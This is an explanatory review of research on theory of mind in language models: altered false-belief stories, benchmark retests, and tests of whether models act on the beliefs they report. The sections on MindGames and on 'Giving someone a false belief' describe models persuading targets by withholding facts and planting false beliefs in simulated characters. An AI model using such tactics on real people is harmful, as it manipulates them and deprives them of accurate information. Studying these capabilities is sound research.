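GPT-3.5 had passed both original stories. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". The model gave "chocolate" a 99% probability as what Sam believes is in the bag, and 82% as what she loves eating, given that she is delighted to have found the bag. In the other, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is at school. The model gave "basket" a 98% probability both as where John thinks the cat is and as where he will look for it.

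Each of Ullman's changes should have led the model to a different answer. The table shows how much probability the model still gave to its old answer, "chocolate" or "basket". The direct question is about what the character believes, and the indirect one is about what Sam loves eating or where the character will look.

| Change to the story | Right answer | Old answer, direct question | Old answer, indirect question |
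|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | popcorn | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | unknown | 98% | 78% |
| A friend Sam trusts has told her to ignore the label | popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | popcorn | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | box | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | box | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to tell him he will move the cat | box | 97% | 94% |
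| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | box | 99% | 54% |

GPT-3.5 still favoured its old answer in 15 of the 16 cases. The exception was the indirect question about the transparent bag. Ullman had originally reported a failure there too, and he later traced the difference to an extra space before a sentence. With that space, the model again preferred "chocolate", at 53%. If an extra space can reverse an answer, one result with one wording is weak evidence of either success or failure.

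Ullman also tried other wordings. The model still got the transparent containers wrong when John looked carefully around the room, and made the same mistake when the cat's tail stuck out of an opaque box. In the bag stories, its answer depended strongly on whether Sam read the label at the end. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) similarly attributes failures on the trusted-friend story to models following the most recent or most noticeable cue instead of keeping track of everything Sam has learned.

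### When does one failure outweigh many successes?

Ullman argues that the eight failures matter even if a model solves most ordinary stories. He gives the example of a machine that correctly answers 100 questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7, then completely fails on 213 × 261. Its average is above 99%, but the one failure suggests that it has memorised the easy answers, because a general method of multiplying would work for larger numbers too.

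This argument works only if the new question requires nothing beyond the ability being tested. A child who knows how to multiply can still get 213 × 261 wrong by forgetting to carry a digit. Ullman concedes that the model may similarly have got the question about the cat on the box wrong because it misunderstood the scene or the word "on", rather than John's mind.

Ullman assumed that his changes wouldn't matter to anyone with theory of mind, but he didn't test people. When Strachan and colleagues gave similar variations to 757 people and the GPT models, the people also failed half of the variations. The researchers couldn't tell whether people and models had followed the familiar script or overlooked physical details such as transparency. Nobody would conclude that these people lack theory of mind, so a model's failure on the same variations is poor evidence that the model lacks it. A model's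 failure on variations that people pass is better evidence.

Ullman expected later models to pass his variations, but he didn't think this would settle whether they have a theory of mind. He argued that people judge minds partly by the process behind the behaviour. For example, it is rude to ignore a person who sincerely wishes us a nice day, but not a recorded message that does the same. Researchers can therefore accept false-belief tasks as a valid test of theory of mind in children and still doubt that a model that passes them has one.

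### Kosinski's reply

In later versions of his study, Kosinski objected that Ullman had picked two of the study's 40 tasks and written eight scenarios that the model failed. He argued that a few failures don't prove that a model can't solve other tasks, or show what proportion it can solve. He added that no experiment can prove that an ability is absent, because failures can have other causes. Underprivileged children once failed an item on an intelligence test because they didn't know what a regatta was. GPT-3.5 might likewise have failed the transparent-bag story because it didn't understand transparency.

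Kosinski is right that hand-picked examples can't establish a failure rate, but Natalie Shapira and colleagues soon measured one by applying Ullman's changes to Kosinski's stories more widely and systematically, in a study known as "Clever Hans". According to *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024), both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right only 18.8% of the time on the stories with transparent containers. A model choosing at random between the label and the contents would be right half the time, so both models were systematically following the label.

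Kosinski's own true-belief controls only partly overlap with Ullman's changes. In one control, a cousin calls Sam after she has read the label and tells her what is really in the bag. GPT-4 completed the sentence with "popcorn" in 99.6% of 1,000 attempts, but a model could get this right by relying on the last thing Sam learned. In Ullman's trusted-friend story, the friend speaks first and the label comes last, so the same approach gives the wrong answer. Only one control for the popcorn story ends with a misleading label, and in that one Sam has already looked inside. GPT-4 did worst on it, though it still answered "popcorn" 88.5% of the time. None of the controls for this story involves a transparent container, so GPT-4's 75% on Kosinski's tasks is compatible with its poor score on the transparent-container tasks.

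### Which inference was missing?

Pi and colleagues tested Kosinski's suggestion about transparency. In one of their stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam" and is delighted. The model must choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. The researchers added one missing step at a time to see which the models needed. They used 14 stories, collected 20 answers to each version, and tested the same releases of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 as Kosinski did.

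| Version of the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent container | 22% | 20% |
| "See-through" instead of "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| Anna looks at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| Anna looks and recognizes what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| Anna looks and recognizes what the label says | not tested | 27% |
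| Anna looks and visualizes what is inside | not tested | 56% |

Stating that people can see through the container made no difference. Stating that Anna looked at it helped somewhat, and it hardly mattered whether she looked before or after reading the label. GPT-4 became reliable when told that she recognized the contents. The last two rows come from follow-up tests, which Pi and colleagues had not planned in advance. Replacing the contents with the label in the added sentence lowered accuracy from 90% to 27%, so a longer story or an extra mention of Anna's mind can't account for the whole gain.

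The results support Kosinski's general point that models can fail because they miss one specific inference, but they count against his example. If GPT-4's only problem had been that it didn't understand transparency, explaining it should have helped. Pi and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove GPT-4 understood the word.

In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann take the results as evidence of gaps in what models know about the physical world, rather than of an inability to represent beliefs. They point out that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. But hints about the physical world made no difference. The hint that helped told GPT-4 what Anna knew, which is much of what the story was supposed to test. Working out what someone knows from what they can see is arguably part of theory of mind, and GPT-4 mostly failed to do it. When told what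 Anna knew, GPT-4 could use the information, but GPT-3.5 was still barely above chance.

### Familiar stories in the training data

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis offered another explanation for the high scores on ordinary stories. Writing in Communications of the ACM just as Ullman's paper appeared, they argued that GPT-3's training data had included many descriptions of these experiments. Scientific articles had cited the two classic papers on false belief more than 11,000 times, and at least seven English Wikipedia articles discussed the experiments. In one of their four examples of failures, which they credit to Eisenberg, Mark moves the bookmark in Anne's copy of *The Fellowship of the Ring*. ChatGPT failed to infer that Anne would expect to find the bookmark where she had left it. It also answered that she should start reading from the new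 page, even though moving the bookmark had not changed how much she had read.

A research assistant wrote Kosinski's new stories in August 2021, and Kosinski reports that the models' training data ended before September of that year. He also argues that a model relying on memorised answers would still have to adapt them to the controls and the reversed stories. These precautions make it unlikely that the models had memorised his wording. They are less effective against Marcus and Davis's argument, because a model can learn the standard plot of a false-belief story and apply it to new names and objects. Kosinski accepts that the models were trained on many such stories, but thinks they may have acquired theory of mind that way, much as children seem to develop it partly through stories.

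Marcus and Davis suggested retraining GPT-3 on text with every mention of these experiments removed. They did not expect anyone to do it.

They also warned against judging progress only by rerunning questions that an older model had failed. In 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 six questions that the 2020 version had failed. It gave reasonable answers to four, and he concluded that the model had improved markedly. But a test made up only of old failures can't detect where a model has got worse. When Marcus and Davis reran their full set of questions, the share of clearly right answers had risen only from 45% to 50%. The newer model also failed some questions that the older one had answered correctly. When asked how many frogs are left on a log if two of six leave and three more join, the 2020 version correctly answered seven, but the 2022 version answered five.

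### A retest on reasoning models

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (January 2026), De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn tested four newer reasoning models: Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. They also tested Claude with its reasoning switched off.

The classic tests were too easy for these models. On stories like the one about Sally and Ann, the only mistake was Grok-3-mini's answer to a second-order question. Every model got full marks on stories about lies, pretence, jokes, white lies and misunderstandings, but a few lost marks on sarcasm and double bluffs.

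De Haan and colleagues wrote new altered stories because Ullman's were public and newer models might have been trained on them. In their version of the self-written label story, Jake fills a shoe box with children's toys and labels it "nike shoes". They asked two questions about each story. An answer with correct reasoning earned full marks, and a nearly correct one earned half. A model could also earn half if it changed its answer when asked to explain. The table gives the average score for each story.

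| Change to the story | Claude | Claude, no reasoning | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent box | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Character cannot read | 100% | 75% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Trusted friend | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Self-written label | 100% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Object moved between transparent containers | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
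| Object on the containers, not in them | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Character hears about the move | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

They also wrote a story for Ullman's question about the person who moves the object, but they report no scores for it.

The newer models' scores aren't strictly comparable with GPT-3.5's probabilities, because the stories and scoring differ from Ullman's. But GPT-3.5 had failed all seven kinds of change on the direct question, and the newer models mostly solved five of them. The classic stories couldn't have shown this progress, because GPT-3.5 had already reached the ceiling on them in Strachan and colleagues' test. A plateau in those scores therefore didn't mean models had stopped improving at tracking beliefs.

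Reasoning seems to have helped. On the five kinds of change that models mostly solve, Claude got full marks with reasoning and 70% without it. Without reasoning, it answered that Jake believed his box contained Nike shoes, even though Jake had put the toys in it. It corrected itself when asked why. De Haan and colleagues take such cases as a sign that models already have the necessary skills and that reasoning helps them use them more reliably. However, each kind of change had only one story, and the grading differed slightly between the two versions of Claude.

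More reasoning can also make a model worse at recognising true beliefs. De Haan and colleagues reproduce scores for o3-mini on the paraphrased ToMi at three levels of reasoning effort. From the lowest level to the highest, its score on false-belief questions rose from 62.5% to 99.5%, while its score on true-belief questions fell from 65.5% to 28.5%. At high effort, it evidently attributed false beliefs to characters too often. In contrast, the true-belief score of OpenAI's o1 rose with more effort, from 37% to 49%, though that is still low.

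### Why do two kinds of change still defeat the models?

In the new story about transparent containers, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water and leaves for school. Lin moves it to an aquarium, and Adu comes back. In the other story the models fail, Lin moves the flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase. The models usually predicted that Adu would look where he had left the flower. The official answer is that he will look in its new place, because he can see it there when he enters the room.

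De Haan and colleagues think that these two changes seem trivial only to someone who can picture the scene. They point to a similar mistake in one of the stories about sarcasm. A boy has spilled flour all over the kitchen, and his father remarks how clean everything is. Claude and Grok-3-mini considered sarcasm but decided that the father hadn't noticed the flour. The models' success with the transparent shoe box is consistent with this explanation, because that story states that you can see what is inside, while readers have to work this out for themselves in the two stories the models get wrong.

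The models may instead be applying the standard plot of a false-belief story. Claude's summary of its reasoning about the suitcase calls the story "a classic false belief task", although Adu can see the flower. Pang and colleagues had predicted this kind of error, and they think a model that wrongly infers a false belief when the container is transparent was probably trained explicitly on such tasks. The failures fit their prediction, but a model could also learn the same habit by reading many false-belief stories. Neither kind of training explains why the models solved the other altered stories, which resemble the classic ones almost as closely.

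The wording of the stories may be the simplest explanation. Both stories that the models fail include the sentence "He doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away," which a reader could easily take to mean that Adu is still mistaken. The same sentence appears in the story where Lin phones Adu about the move, which the models mostly solved, but there the call makes clear what Adu has learned. Asking where he will "look for" the flower also suggests that he hasn't seen it yet. In Ullman's story about the cat on the box, John looks around the room before the question, but de Haan and colleagues left that detail out of their version. They did not test people on the new stories, but given how many of the earlier variations people failed, some would probably also say that Adu will look on the chest.

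Ambiguity may explain a large part of these zeros, but it can't explain all the earlier failures. GPT-3.5 got the transparent containers wrong even when John looked carefully around the room, and GPT-4 was right only 40% of the time when Anna looked at the container after reading the label. More recent models may no longer have this weakness. To find out, researchers could give people and models several versions of the suitcase story:

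- Leave out the sentence about what Adu doesn't know. If models then answer correctly, the wording was to blame.
- Add that Adu looks around the room. If people now answer correctly and models don't, the models are failing to infer what he sees.
- Add that he sees the flower on the suitcase. A model that still answers "the chest" is probably following the standard plot.

No known study has retested Ullman's variations on models released in 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from *CoMMET* (2026), a benchmark for models that can process images as well as text, which covers models as recent as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Models scored near-perfectly on simple tasks and much lower on harder ones, especially those that ask why a character did something. They also made mistakes on a task about people with different beliefs, which differs from the classic false-belief stories. Some named a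 place that wasn't one of the two options, and others answered that the location was unknown. These results suggest that success on one type of task still doesn't carry over reliably to others, but they don't show whether the newest models would correctly answer the question about Adu's flower.

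## Do models act on the beliefs they can report?

In the theory-of-mind tests described so far, including the altered stories, a model answers questions about what someone else believes or will do. These tests don't show whether the model would act on its answers. Several research groups have recently tested this with games, persuasion and simulated households. Most models did worse at acting than at answering, though GPT-5 did about equally well at both on one test. The studies cover too few generations of models to show how fast the ability to act is improving.

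### Literal and functional theory of mind

*Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. We assume that a person playing rock, paper, scissors who expects the other player to choose rock will choose paper. *Position* argues that we can't assume this of language models, because the reasoning behind a model's prediction may not affect its choice of action.

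They measure literal theory of mind by the share of a partner's moves that a model predicts correctly. For functional theory of mind they use regret, the points a model loses compared with the best possible play against that partner:

regret per round = (1/T) · Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

T is the number of rounds, rₜ is the model's score in round t, and r*ₜ is the score the best strategy would have gotten.

In their simplest experiment, a model plays 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that makes the same move every time. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The best strategy scores 1 point per round and random play averages 0, so random play has a regret of 1. The researchers separately asked the model to predict its partner's moves, then calculated what its regret would have been if it had always played the best reply to its prediction.

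| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

LLaMA-2 70B predicted almost every move correctly but played hardly better than chance. The small version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, played almost perfectly even though more than a third of its predictions were wrong.

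That model did much worse against partners that play tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move. In rock-paper-scissors, its regret rose to 0.91, compared with 0.22 for the learning program. In the prisoner's dilemma, it correctly predicted 89% of such a partner's moves but lost 4.8 points a round, compared with 0.25 for the program. It beat the program only in a coordination game called the battle of the sexes.

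The size of the gap also depends on how researchers ask for the predictions, because a model's literal score can change with the prompt, as its functional score can. When Mixtral had to write out its reasoning first, it correctly predicted only 33.5% of the moves in rock, paper, scissors, which is no better than guessing. If it had followed those predictions, it would have lost 1.00 a round instead of 0.65.

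### Persuading someone whose beliefs are hidden

Tracking beliefs doesn't help against a player that always chooses rock. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces MindGames, a persuasion game in which the partner's beliefs and wishes determine the outcome.

A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the speed of AI development and public trust, so there are nine facts, four of which the target doesn't know. In one game, the persuader wants proposal A, while the target at first prefers C but dislikes fast development and values public trust. If the persuader reveals that A would slow development and that C would speed it up, the target switches to A. But if the target also learns that B would slow development and increase trust, it chooses B. The persuader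 can't lie, so to win it has to reveal the two facts about A and C and withhold the two about B.

The target is a program that always picks the proposal that best fits its preferences, given the information it has. It answers questions about both truthfully but volunteers nothing. The persuader can see the target's information and preferences in the "revealed" condition but has to ask about them in the "hidden" condition. The persuader succeeds if the target chooses the persuader's proposal. Revealing facts at random would succeed at most about 7.5% of the time, and the researchers set the level to beat at 10%.

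They collected about 200 games per condition from 124 people and tested five models, focusing on OpenAI's o1-preview. In a follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had the newer o3 play 200 games and compared it with the same people.

| Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 29% | 22% |
| o1-preview | 11 points below people | 78% |
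| o3 | 6% | 65% |

The 2025 paper gives slightly inconsistent figures for o1-preview's score in the hidden condition, all between 10% and 20%. Neither model did significantly better than the 10% baseline. When shown what the target knew and wanted, both models did far better than people.

In the hidden condition, the models mostly failed because they didn't ask what the target knew and wanted. People asked about all of it in about 40% of games, while models did in at most 23%. o1-preview revealed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people. Once the target has learned too much, it picks the wrong proposal and nothing can change its choice.

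A model can score poorly against this target and still persuade people. When Moore and colleagues replaced the program with people who had been given the same preferences, o3 succeeded in 51% of hidden games and human persuaders in 34%. With only 43 and 44 games, that difference could be due to chance, but o3's lead in the revealed condition was statistically significant. The researchers also excluded 182 of 413 games because the target's first choice didn't fit the assigned preferences. Still, o3 did far better with people than against the program, where it succeeded in 6% of games. People may volunteer information that the program withholds, or respond to rhetoric that has no effect on it. Success at persuading people is therefore poor evidence that a model has worked out what they believe.

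### Giving someone a false belief

Rhetoric and politeness can confound tests of persuasion that rely on conversation. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, June 2026) tests persuasion without it. In the classic false-belief task, the model reads about a character who has come to believe something untrue, but in this study the model has to create the false belief by moving people and objects between rooms.

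One example has three goals: Olivia is in the cafeteria, the laptop is in reception, and Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room. One solution is to move Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. Olivia must leave before the last step so that she doesn't see it. Characters always go where the model sends them and believe only what they have seen. The model succeeds only if every goal is true at the end.

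Slater and colleagues tested six models on 600 tasks, 440 of which involved at least one false belief. Each task also had a question-answering version, in which the model read a story where the goals had already come true and answered a question about each goal, such as where Olivia believes the laptop is. The model passed if it answered every question correctly. The table gives the results for the false-belief tasks, calculated from the published counts.

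| Model | Release | Answers the questions | Creates the beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 10% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 81% | 36% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 81% | 48% |
| People | | not tested | 55% |

GPT-5 scored 24.8 percentage points above people at creating false beliefs, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 18.4 points below them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score did not differ significantly from people's.

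GPT-5 also had no significant gap between answering and acting, but it didn't pass the same tasks in both versions. In 74 tasks it created the right beliefs but got the questions wrong, and in 62 it did the reverse. So even for GPT-5, a correct answer about a situation barely predicted whether it could bring that situation about.

The human score is a rough benchmark. Forty people attempted 15 tasks once each, after passing two practice tasks that screened out anyone who couldn't use the system. They dragged figures around a screen, while the models worked in text. The researchers switched to this interface because people did unexpectedly badly in a text-only pilot. Whether GPT-5 is better than people at this depends partly on which interface makes the comparison fairer.

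### Coordinating with a partner

In Slater's tasks, the other characters do as they are told. Two further studies use partners that make their own decisions.

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, published a test in July 2026 that is based on Schelling points. A Schelling point is an option that stands out enough for people to choose it when they have to match each other without communicating. Two copies of the same model each get a profession and the same four words, and they win if they pick the same word. In one game, a tailor and a surgeon choose from "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The expected choice depends on who knows what:

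- If both know each other's profession, they should choose "stitches", which is related to both.
- If only the tailor knows the other's profession, both should choose "scalpel". The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, and the tailor should realise this.
- If neither knows, they should choose "bicycle", the only word unrelated to either profession.

Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models on ten sets of words, with three different prompts. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time in the first two conditions. When only one player knew the other's profession, most other models did so in about 20–30% of games, whereas two players choosing at random would both pick a particular word about 6% of the time. When neither player knew, nearly all the models failed unless the prompt told them to think about what the other player knew, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled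 without it.

These results probably overstate Gemini's lead, because Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the sets of words, which may reflect its own associations. No people have taken the test, so nobody knows how many would choose "bicycle". The words can also hint at the other player's job. For example, a tailor who sees "scalpel" on the list could guess that the other player works in medicine and choose "stitches".

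*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) places agents in a simulated 3D household. The 300 tasks involve two or more agents who know different things, can't enter every room and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent knows which cabinet an object belongs on, and another has to put it there. A run succeeds if everything is in the right place at the end. Afterwards, each agent answers questions about what the others know. The seven models tested include Gemini Pro and Flash, GPT-5.4 and o3.

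In the headline result, no model completed any task on the hard half of the benchmark in all three of its runs, while models answered belief questions correctly 45% of the time. These two figures use different measures. The table uses the same measure for both task completion and belief questions, and averages the seven models' scores.

| | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the task, single run | 19% | 5% |
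| Answers the belief questions, single run | 19% | 45% |
| Completes the task in all three runs | 6% | 0% |
| Answers the belief questions in all three runs | 6% | 16% |

On the standard tasks, models show no average gap between acting and answering. Gemini Flash acted better than it answered, completing 42.5% of runs and answering 27.5% of the questions correctly. A large gap appears only on the hard tasks, where models' answers improve more than their actions worsen. To generate both sets, the researchers gave a coding agent examples of existing tasks. Models had failed 90% of the examples used for the hard set and 80% of those used for the standard set. This selects for tasks on which models act badly, but not for ones on which they answer badly, so it would tend to widen the gap by itself.

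Juneja and colleagues examined 40 of the failures by hand and attributed 37 to poor coordination. In one, the agent that knew the right cabinet named it only after its partners had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong cabinet. In another, an agent repeatedly asked a partner to do something in a room the partner couldn't enter.

### Seeing what someone else sees

The most direct evidence of a gap comes from a much simpler task. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) tested nine models that can process images, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on the Director Task. In this task, a figure called the director stands on the far side of a table and asks for a block to be moved. A partition hides one block from the director but not from the model. If the hidden block is the largest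 and the director asks for "the largest block", the director must mean the largest one they can see.

The nine models correctly identified the blocks the director could see 71% of the time, but picked the right block to move only 12% of the time. Gemini 3.0 Pro picked the right block in all 12 scenes, Claude Opus 4.7 in one, and the other seven models in none.

Many models did better when the same prompt first asked what the director could see. GPT-5.5 went from zero correct answers to ten of 12 and Gemini 3.5 Flash from zero to all 12, but GPT-5.4 stayed at zero. Most of these models can evidently use the director's point of view but don't unless something prompts them to.

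People make this mistake too. In earlier studies, adults' accuracy was about 44 points lower when they had to act on the director's view than when they only had to report it. The models' average gap was 59 points, within the range for children and teenagers. This comparison is crude because the gap doesn't show how high either score was. A model that got five of 12 visibility questions right and moved the wrong block every time would have a gap of 42 points, close to the adults' gap.

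The same models also described short silent animations in which one triangle coaxes, mocks or deceives another. They saw each animation as a single picture containing 16 frames. Three other language models rated how much intention the descriptions attributed to the triangles, on a scale from 0 to 5. The nine models averaged 2.3, and all of them, including Gemini 3.0 Pro with its perfect score on the Director Task, fell below the average of 4.3 for typical adults in an earlier study. No model came closest to typical adults on both tasks. Part of the shortfall may be due to differences in how the test was run, since the adults watched the films and human raters scored their descriptions. But the mismatch between the two tasks is another reason not to treat theory of mind as a single ability that one score can measure.

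### Is the problem planning or memory?

Acting on a belief also takes planning and memory, so a model could fail these tests for reasons unrelated to understanding other minds. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that a persuader in MindGames must keep track of up to 17 pieces of information. In their follow-up, they add that o3's failures could reflect limits in planning or working memory, or trouble with such an unhelpful partner. Several of the studies include checks for other causes of failure like these, with mixed results.

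The rock, paper, scissors results support it. Riemer and colleagues told a newer model, LLaMA-3 70B, what its partner was about to play. The model had nothing left to predict but still lost 0.24 points a round, or 0.15 when the prompt stressed that it should maximise its score. The learning program lost 0.08 without this help. LLaMA-3's remaining losses can't be failures to understand the partner. Riemer and colleagues attribute them to difficulty reasoning over a long record of past rounds.

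In MindGames, o1-preview's success in the revealed condition shows that it could work out which facts to disclose. But that condition can be won with a single message, while the hidden one requires several steps. To find out what was missing, Moore and colleagues changed the hidden condition so that on each turn the model had to choose between asking a question and revealing a fact. Given this choice, o1-preview won 80% of 20 games. A hint that it might want to ask about the target's preferences had not helped. Its ability to carry out the whole plan once asking was an explicit option is evidence against a general limit on its planning or memory. Moore and colleagues argue that knowing to ask is itself part of theory of mind. That is reasonable, but not knowing to ask is a narrower failing than being unable to reason about what someone knows.

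The true-belief tasks in Slater's study use the same rooms and actions as the false-belief tasks. The published statistics imply that Claude 3 Haiku solved about 88% of the true-belief tasks, almost as many as people did, but only one of the 440 false-belief tasks. Haiku could clearly use the interface and carry out a series of moves. But false-belief tasks require more planning, because the moves must happen in the right order with someone out of the room, while a true belief can often be created by putting everything in its place as everyone watches. Tasks with more goals were also harder for both people and models, so planning or memory must account for some of the failures.

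Juneja and colleagues tried to rule out other causes in advance by giving every agent all the private information and discarding tasks that the agents still couldn't complete. This check removes physically impossible tasks, which made up 51% of those generated without it. But agents that already have all the information don't need to decide what to tell whom with very few messages. That decision is partly a planning problem, so the check doesn't rule out poor planning as a cause of failure.

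Limits in planning and memory are least able to explain the models' mistakes on the Director Task, where the model only has to name one block. In a control version, the right block was also the one that best fitted the request from the model's own side of the table. All seven models that took this version got at least 11 of 12 right, so they understood the pictures and the instruction. If the models were running out of memory, adding a fourth block to the scene should have made the original mistake more common, but it didn't.

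The objection also works in reverse, because a model can succeed at a functional test without any theory of mind. The learning program that outplayed most of the language models in rock, paper, scissors only keeps a table of previous moves and the points they earned. Riemer and colleagues accept this, since they define functional theory of mind by what an agent achieves rather than how. Their definition also doesn't distinguish failures caused by poor planning from those caused by a poor understanding of the partner, a difference that matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether models understand other minds.

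### A lag, a separate trend or too few points?

If functional scores merely lag behind question-answering scores, newer models should clearly outperform older ones on the same functional test. The table lists comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same company.

| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| MindGames, hidden | o1-preview, 10–20% | o3, 6% |
| MindGames, revealed | o1-preview, 78% | o3, 65% |
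| Creating false beliefs | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 48% |
| EnactToM, standard tasks | o3, 12.5% | GPT-5.4, 17.5% |
| Director Task | GPT-5.4, 0 of 12 | GPT-5.5, 0 of 12 |
| Director Task, asked about the director's view first | GPT-5.4, 0 of 12 | GPT-5.5, 10 of 12 |

Only two of the six rows show a clear improvement, and one of those compares a small model with a larger one, so it can't separate the effect of size from that of age. The EnactToM comparison is biased against GPT-5.4 because Juneja and colleagues used that model's failures to generate the tasks. The Schelling-point test includes two generations of Google's open Gemma models, and the newer generation seems to have done better. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and the largest Gemma 4 model consistently reasoned in line with what each player knew.

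Slater's study comes closest to testing whether acting lags behind answering, because it has matched questions and actions. Both improved greatly between the Haiku models of 2024 and the larger models of 2025, so the data show no delay between the two. However, three of the four newer models act worse than they answer. Release dates don't explain which ones do, since OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came out within days of each other but are 43 points apart at creating false beliefs.

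There are therefore too few data points to tell whether models' ability to act on beliefs lags behind their ability to report them or follows a separate trend. No functional test covers three successive generations of comparable size from one company, and GPT-5, the model that did best in Slater's study, appears in none of the other studies.

For the same reason, a plateau on question-answering tests would not show that models had stopped getting better at acting on beliefs. The four newer models score within eight points of each other on the question-answering version of Slater's tasks, with GPT-5 last, but their scores span 46 points on the acting version, with GPT-5 first.

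## What would show the underlying competence?

Researchers observe only a model's behaviour, whether they test its answers or its actions, and they disagree about what that behaviour is meant to show. Hu and colleagues think much of the dispute over theory of mind in language models comes from two different meanings of "having" it. The same test scores support a different forecast under each meaning.

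### Matching people's answers or their computation

When people watch someone act, they infer what that person believes or wants. Hu and colleagues describe this as a function f that takes an action A and returns a mental state M. Given the same action, a language model uses its own function f′ to return an answer M′. Under the first meaning of theory of mind, the model only has to give the answers people give (M′ = M). Under the second, it must also reach those answers by the same kind of computation (f′ = f).

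Some researchers also require the computation to resemble a theory. It would contain a model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and would work backwards from an action to the beliefs and desires that best explain it. But psychologists disagree about whether people do this. People might instead imagine what they would do in the other person's place, or read mental states directly from visible features. So nobody can yet specify exactly which computation a language model would have to match.

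In the mirror test, researchers put a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and show it a mirror. If it touches its own forehead, they conclude that it recognises its reflection. Hu and colleagues imagine an engineer who programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without showing that it recognises itself, but this wouldn't make the test useless for children. Touching the dot is good evidence of self-recognition only if the test-taker has no easier way of producing that movement.

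On this view, people who disagree about whether models have theory of mind can both be right, because those who say yes are mostly talking about the models' answers and those who say no are mostly talking about the computation behind them. Hu and colleagues prefer to define theory of mind by the computation, because nobody could write a test for every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible.

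### Two forecasts from the same score

Ullman's comparison with multiplication can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose a program stores the products of all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 1 to 100. It scores 100% on a test that uses only those numbers, but 1% on a test that uses numbers from 1 to 1,000, because there are a million possible pairs. A program that can multiply scores 100% on both tests. Since the two programs get the same score on the first test, that score alone can't predict how a program will do on the second.

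Their future progress would differ too. If developers gave the first program 1,000 random questions from the second test every month and stored the answers it lacked, its score would rise by about 0.1 percentage points a month. That rate would depend entirely on how fast the developers added entries.

Someone who cares only about whether models' answers match people's can project the trend in scores fairly directly, as long as future questions resemble past ones. The limit is then how far people agree with each other, which may not be full marks. In the experiment on the curse of knowledge, GPT-5's estimates matched people's less well because they were more accurate. Someone who cares about how the models compute their answers has to ask first whether they have a general method. If they do, high scores should carry over to new kinds of question; otherwise, scores should start low again on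 each new kind, however high they are on the old ones.

### Accept the tests or discard them?

In the first version of his study, Kosinski argued that if language models pass the standard tests, we must either accept the tests and credit the models with theory of mind, or deny that the models have it and reconsider whether the tests measure it in people. Ullman describes him as choosing the first option. Kosinski is more cautious in the final version, where he writes that some correct answers probably came from memory or unknown language patterns and leaves the question to the reader.

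Ullman argues that we can accept the tests as evidence of theory of mind in children and still doubt that a model that passes them has it. Children have had far less language input than a model, and we have reason to think they are built differently, so a child without theory of mind would find it harder to pass some other way.

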